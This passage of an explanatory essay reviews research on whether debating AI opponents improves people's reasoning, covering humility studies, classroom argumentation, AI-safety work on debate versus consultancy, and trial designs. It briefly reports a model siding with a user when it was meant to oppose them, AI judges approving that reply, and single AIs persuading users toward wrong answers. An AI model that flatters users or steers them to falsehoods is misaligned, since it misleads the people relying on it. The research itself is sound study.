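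*Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion*, a 2000 survey of 1,684 Americans, found that people who meet more disagreement tend to have larger argument repertoires. But a survey can't show whether disagreement taught them the reasons or whether people who know more reasons enjoy arguing. High scorers are also more committed to their political parties, according to the reference page *Argument repertoire*, so being able to list the other side's reasons doesn't necessarily make anyone more open to them.

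An AI can raise this score just by supplying the reasons. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot added arguments nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments participants brought up, even when they knew it was an AI. That may improve a discussion, but participants need only memory to repeat an argument they read a few minutes earlier. The score also doesn't measure the quality of an argument, so "lions kill too" counts as much as Carruthers's theory.

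*Integrative complexity* measures how a person connects reasons rather than how many they have. Psychologists including Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed a scale on which trained coders score a passage from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if it sees only one side and 3 if it recognises a second reasonable perspective. To score 5, it must relate the perspectives to each other, for example by explaining when one should outweigh the other. It scores 7 if it fits them into a wider framework. In case A, "animals feel pain, so their suffering matters" would score 1. The user could reach 5 by explaining why fair agreement accounts for promises but not for cruelty.

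A person can fake some complexity with phrases such as "on the other hand", which chatbots use so often that users may pick up the habit. A complex view can also be wrong. Tetlock and two colleagues found in 1994 that American politicians who sought a compromise over slavery before the Civil War reasoned in more complex ways than abolitionists did. A debate opponent that made every user's reasoning more complex might just be pushing them to compromise.

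Researchers can also give the ideological Turing test to users instead of models. After a debate in case B, the Christian writes an argument for atheism, and atheist judges try to tell it from texts by real atheists. The Christian could cheat by copying the AI's paragraphs. A tester can make this harder by waiting two weeks, taking away the transcript, and asking the Christian to answer a new objection as an atheist would. Even passing honestly shows only that the Christian understands atheism, not that their judgment is good, since a skilled propagandist may understand opponents very well.

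### A dialogue that raised intellectual humility

*Intellectual humility* means recognizing that your own beliefs may be wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate themselves on statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." This measure is weak because anyone can agree with such a statement and then refuse to listen.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested whether a conversation could raise people's intellectual humility scores. They randomly assigned 400 people in the United States to one of two chats with GPT-4.1. In the 12-minute treatment, the model taught participants what intellectual humility is, then had them apply it to examples and invent their own. It used a Socratic style, asking one open question at a time. The control group spent about as long discussing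 healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

On a scale from 1 to 7, humility rose by 0.26 points in the treatment group and 0.07 in the control group. The difference of 0.19 points is a standardised effect of *g* = 0.46. Among the 346 people who completed every stage, the difference was the same size two weeks later (*g* = 0.41). About 14.5% of the treatment group improved by more than measurement error would normally explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

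The effect of 0.19 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's starting humility scores (0.76), which is still a good result for 12 minutes. The standardised effect (*g* = 0.46) is larger because it divides the 0.19 points by the spread in how much people *changed*, which was small because most people hardly changed.

A more serious difficulty is that the conversation taught the trait the questionnaire measured. The model was instructed to promote awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs, and the six statements cover much the same things. Participants may have become humbler, or only learned which answers a humble person gives. The lasting effect is some evidence against a passing wish to please, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that they only learned the answers.

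Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by arguing that scores on such scales correlate with relevant behaviour, such as seeking information. They add that behaviour can mislead, because someone may be polite in a disagreement only to avoid conflict. These are fair points, but they don't establish that people whose scores rose after the chat also reasoned better.

The experiment also provides little evidence about debate opponents. The model was instructed to be friendly and accepting, and it never argued against anything the participants believed. The only adversarial chat, about cats and dogs, was part of the control condition. The control group as a whole barely changed, which weakly suggests that arguing with an AI about something trivial doesn't raise humility by itself.

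### Practice in classrooms and with AI

Some of the best evidence that arguing improves reasoning comes from a three-year study that Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell report in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking* (2011). Two classes at an American middle school spent two lessons a week on questions such as whether parents should be allowed to homeschool their children. Pairs of pupils argued by chat software with classmates who disagreed, then reviewed the transcripts. A third class discussed similar questions with a teacher and wrote 14 essays a year, while the debaters wrote 4.

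Every year, all the pupils wrote about whether experienced teachers should earn more, which neither group had studied. By the end of the second year, the debaters' essays did more to criticise the opposing plan, rather than only praise their own, even though the debaters had practised writing far less. The debaters also did better on a new question about assisted dying at the end of the third year. But no pupil in either group admitted a weakness in their own position, or a strength in the other, until that final year. Making such admissions is closer to reflective judgment than criticising an opponent is. The main comparison included only three classes, so differences between teachers might also explain part of the result.

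In *Contemplating the Opposition*, Iordanou and Kuhn (2019) set out to test Mill's claim that people need to hear objections from those who believe them. They randomly assigned six classes of 10- and 11-year-olds to discuss gas and solar power either with classmates who disagreed or with classmates on their own side. Both groups saw the same 24 pieces of information and prepared for a debate. Students who had talked to opponents used evidence better in their final essays, including essays on banning cigarettes, a topic they hadn't discussed.

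This supports having an opponent, but it can't show that the opponent must be sincere, because one group of pupils faced sincere disagreement and the other faced none. Testing Mill's claim would require another group whose partners argued for an assigned side, as a debate opponent does.

Studies of AI have been shorter and less encouraging. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which students on a research-methods course used a chatbot designed to ask Socratic questions. They showed no gain on a standardised test of critical thinking and got no better at reasoning about how AI might influence people's beliefs. They most often used the chatbot to confirm what they already thought, which would be harder to do with a debate opponent. One pilot can't show that the method fails, and the test may have missed some benefits. Such tests concentrate on logic and methods of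 inquiry, but reflective judgment also depends on what people assume about knowledge, as the University of Michigan explains.

Other researchers evaluate the AI's replies instead of the user's learning. In the 2025 Touché competition, AI systems debated simulated users on 100 topics, replying five times on each. The organisers' annotators marked whether each reply satisfied the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which are to say the right amount, have evidence for what one says, be relevant and be clear. Among the six competing models that *DS@GT ARC at Touché* describes, GPT-4.1 scored highest, averaging 0.70 across the maxims, and Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.42. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.62.

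A model can score well with AI judges without opposing anyone. In one exchange, a simulated user argued that the Earth isn't flat, and GPT-4.1 replied with further evidence that it isn't. Six AI judges passed the reply on all four maxims, while the human annotators failed it on all four because it took the user's side. Models from the same company agreed especially closely, so adding more AI judges wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake. A trial of debate opponents therefore needs people to check at least some of the scoring. Even if the opponent is perfect, the user may learn nothing from the debate.

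### One AI arguing a side or two AIs arguing both

A user could watch two AIs argue opposite sides and question them both, instead of arguing with one. AI safety researchers study this because people may one day need to supervise systems that know far more than they do. In *debate*, two AIs defend opposing answers before a judge. In *consultancy*, a single AI defends an assigned answer, whether or not it is right. Consultancy resembles using a debate opponent when the AI argues against the judge's first answer.

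Early results depended on whether people or AIs were arguing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74% after hearing from one. With AIs arguing, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from one AI, partly because the AIs of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which stronger models could read a text hidden from weaker judges. Debates between the stronger models helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. So stronger advocacy can help judges find the right answer, at least when each side has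 an advocate.

The later work used claims that people already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim true or false, questioned either one or two versions of GPT-4o over three rounds, and judged the claim again. Debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI, which argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

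The sessions in which a single AI opposed the participant's first answer come closest to a requested debate. When the participant was wrong at first and the AI argued for the right answer, the participant ended with the right answer 75% of the time. When the participant was right at first and the AI argued for a wrong answer, the participant gave up the right answer 51% of the time. This is the concession measure from the last section applied to users, and the 24-point difference shows that they could tell good opposition from bad to some extent. But more participants started out right than wrong, so overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

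Debate also helped people judge how far to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one AI. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing one AI.

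Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single AI argued its case. The debate group's gain looks more impressive than its lead over the other group because it started lower. The final scores differed by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues also asked people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. They got 58.4% right, but guessing would get about 50%, and the sample was too small to show that the benefit had carried over.

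This is fairly good evidence that two-sided debate is safer for someone who wants to decide whether a factual claim is true. It is less clear that such debate trains judgment better. Unlike Kuhn's pupils, a person watching two AIs doesn't have to build a case or answer an objection, and may do worse when nobody else supplies the rebuttal.

### A trial with five groups

A direct comparison would randomly assign people to one of five activities and give every group the same amount of time.

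| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Strong opponent | Argue with an AI that makes the best case against their view |
| Weak opponent | Argue with an AI that makes a poor case against their view |
| Two-sided debate | Question two AIs that defend opposite sides |
| Socratic questions | Answer questions from an AI that takes no side |
| No dialogue | Write about the question alone |

People in the last group still think about the question, so any advantage over them doesn't come just from spending time on it. Having the weak opponent secretly give people bad arguments would be the deception that a debate app should avoid, so participants could agree in advance to face an opponent whose strength they won't know until the end.

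One session is probably too little. A more realistic trial would have six sessions over three weeks, each on a different moral or religious question that the participant cares about. Before each session, participants would write down their position and reasons without AI, as de Jong and colleagues recommend. The researchers would test them right after the last session and again a month later. Participants would take the tests without AI, on a new question. Someone who had debated the treatment of animals and the death penalty might write about assisted dying, so they couldn't do well just by remembering what an opponent had said.

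The main test could be an essay on the new question. People from both sides of that dispute would score it without knowing the writer's group. They would ask whether the essay states the strongest objection to its conclusion, answers that objection, and reaches a conclusion that fits the reasons given. In a second test, participants would sort sound arguments from unsound ones, with equal numbers of each on both sides. Someone who accepts every argument for their own side would do poorly, however humble they claimed to be. The other measures would help explain the results. It would be a mistake to look at all of them and report only those that improved. Comparing four groups with the no-dialogue group on six measures makes 24 tests, and about one would look significant by chance even if nothing worked.

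The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*). For *d* = 0.3, *n* is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 per group and 875 in total. With an effect of that size, a random member of the better group would outscore a random member of the other 58% of the time.

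If 13.5% of participants drop out, as in Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, the researchers should recruit about 203 per group. They would need about 248 finishers per group to make four comparisons with the no-dialogue group while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. If participants also write an essay before the first session, and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the final ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by 36%.

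The difference between strong and weak opponents is the hardest to detect, because both groups practise arguing. If the true difference is *d* = 0.15, the trial needs about 700 people in each of those two groups. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, but a university might have to drop some of the other groups. A small study that found no difference would be poor evidence that the opponent's strength doesn't matter.

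### Letting a coin choose the AI's side

The trial measures whether people reason better, but a company may also want to know how much its AI influences their conclusions. Researchers can measure this even on a moral question with no agreed answer, such as whether the death penalty is just. They need undecided users, because an opponent has to argue against whatever view a user already holds. For each undecided user, a coin toss decides whether the AI argues for or against, and the researchers compare the two groups' final beliefs. The toss provides no evidence about the moral question, so any difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from the arbitrary choice of which side the AI argued.

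These invented figures show average belief that the death penalty is justified, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| When researchers ask | AI argued for | AI argued against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Straight after it | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| After the AI gives the best replies | 53 | 49 | 4 |
| Two weeks later | 52 | 49 | 3 |

Averages can hide which side people choose, so the researchers should also count the people on each side. Suppose that, straight after the debate, 58% of one group support the death penalty and 42% of the other do. Then at least 16 in every 100 people would have given the opposite answer if the coin toss had put them in the other group.

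Rahman and colleagues' experiment is a real example with factual claims, because the single AI was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Their results work out to 84% of sessions ending with the right answer when the AI argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood, although the two sets of sessions started out about equally accurate. This 47-point gap shows how much can depend on which side an AI takes, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a debate about the death penalty, because participants had to choose between true and false and many had strong views about COVID-19.

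Some gap between the groups is reasonable straight after a one-sided debate, because they have heard different arguments. If both cases are better than people expected, both groups have a reason to move towards the side they heard. But users who know that an AI will present the best case for one side should expect that case to sound good, and should move away from it if it sounds worse than expected. Over many questions, users with accurate expectations would move away from the AI's side about as much as towards it, so the average gap would be close to zero. A large average gap across dozens of questions would suggest that users fail to allow for how one-sided the case is.

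The gap that remains after both groups have heard the best replies is harder to excuse, because by then everyone has had access to both sides. We can't calculate how large a gap is acceptable. On a policy question, a gap of three points after two weeks seems tolerable, particularly if a newspaper column produces a similar gap in the same test. For a decision such as whether to leave a church, the number of people whose choice depends on the toss matters more than the average, and even a few in every hundred is a good reason to change how the debate ends.

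A company should set a limit on the gap before seeing the results, and collect enough data to show that the gap is below it. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 5 points. If the measured gap were 3 points, the true gap could be as large as 8. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,200 people per group.

The gap also doesn't show whether the AI argues equally well for both sides. If its case for the death penalty moves people up by 9 points and its case against moves them down by 3, the gap is still 12, but average opinion has shifted 3 points towards the death penalty. This could easily happen, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuade better when defending their own view. Adding a group of undecided people who don't debate would show whether opinion would have shifted anyway.

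An opponent too weak to influence anyone would also produce a gap of zero, so that result alone doesn't show that the debates work. The company would have better evidence if users also became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones on a question they had never debated.
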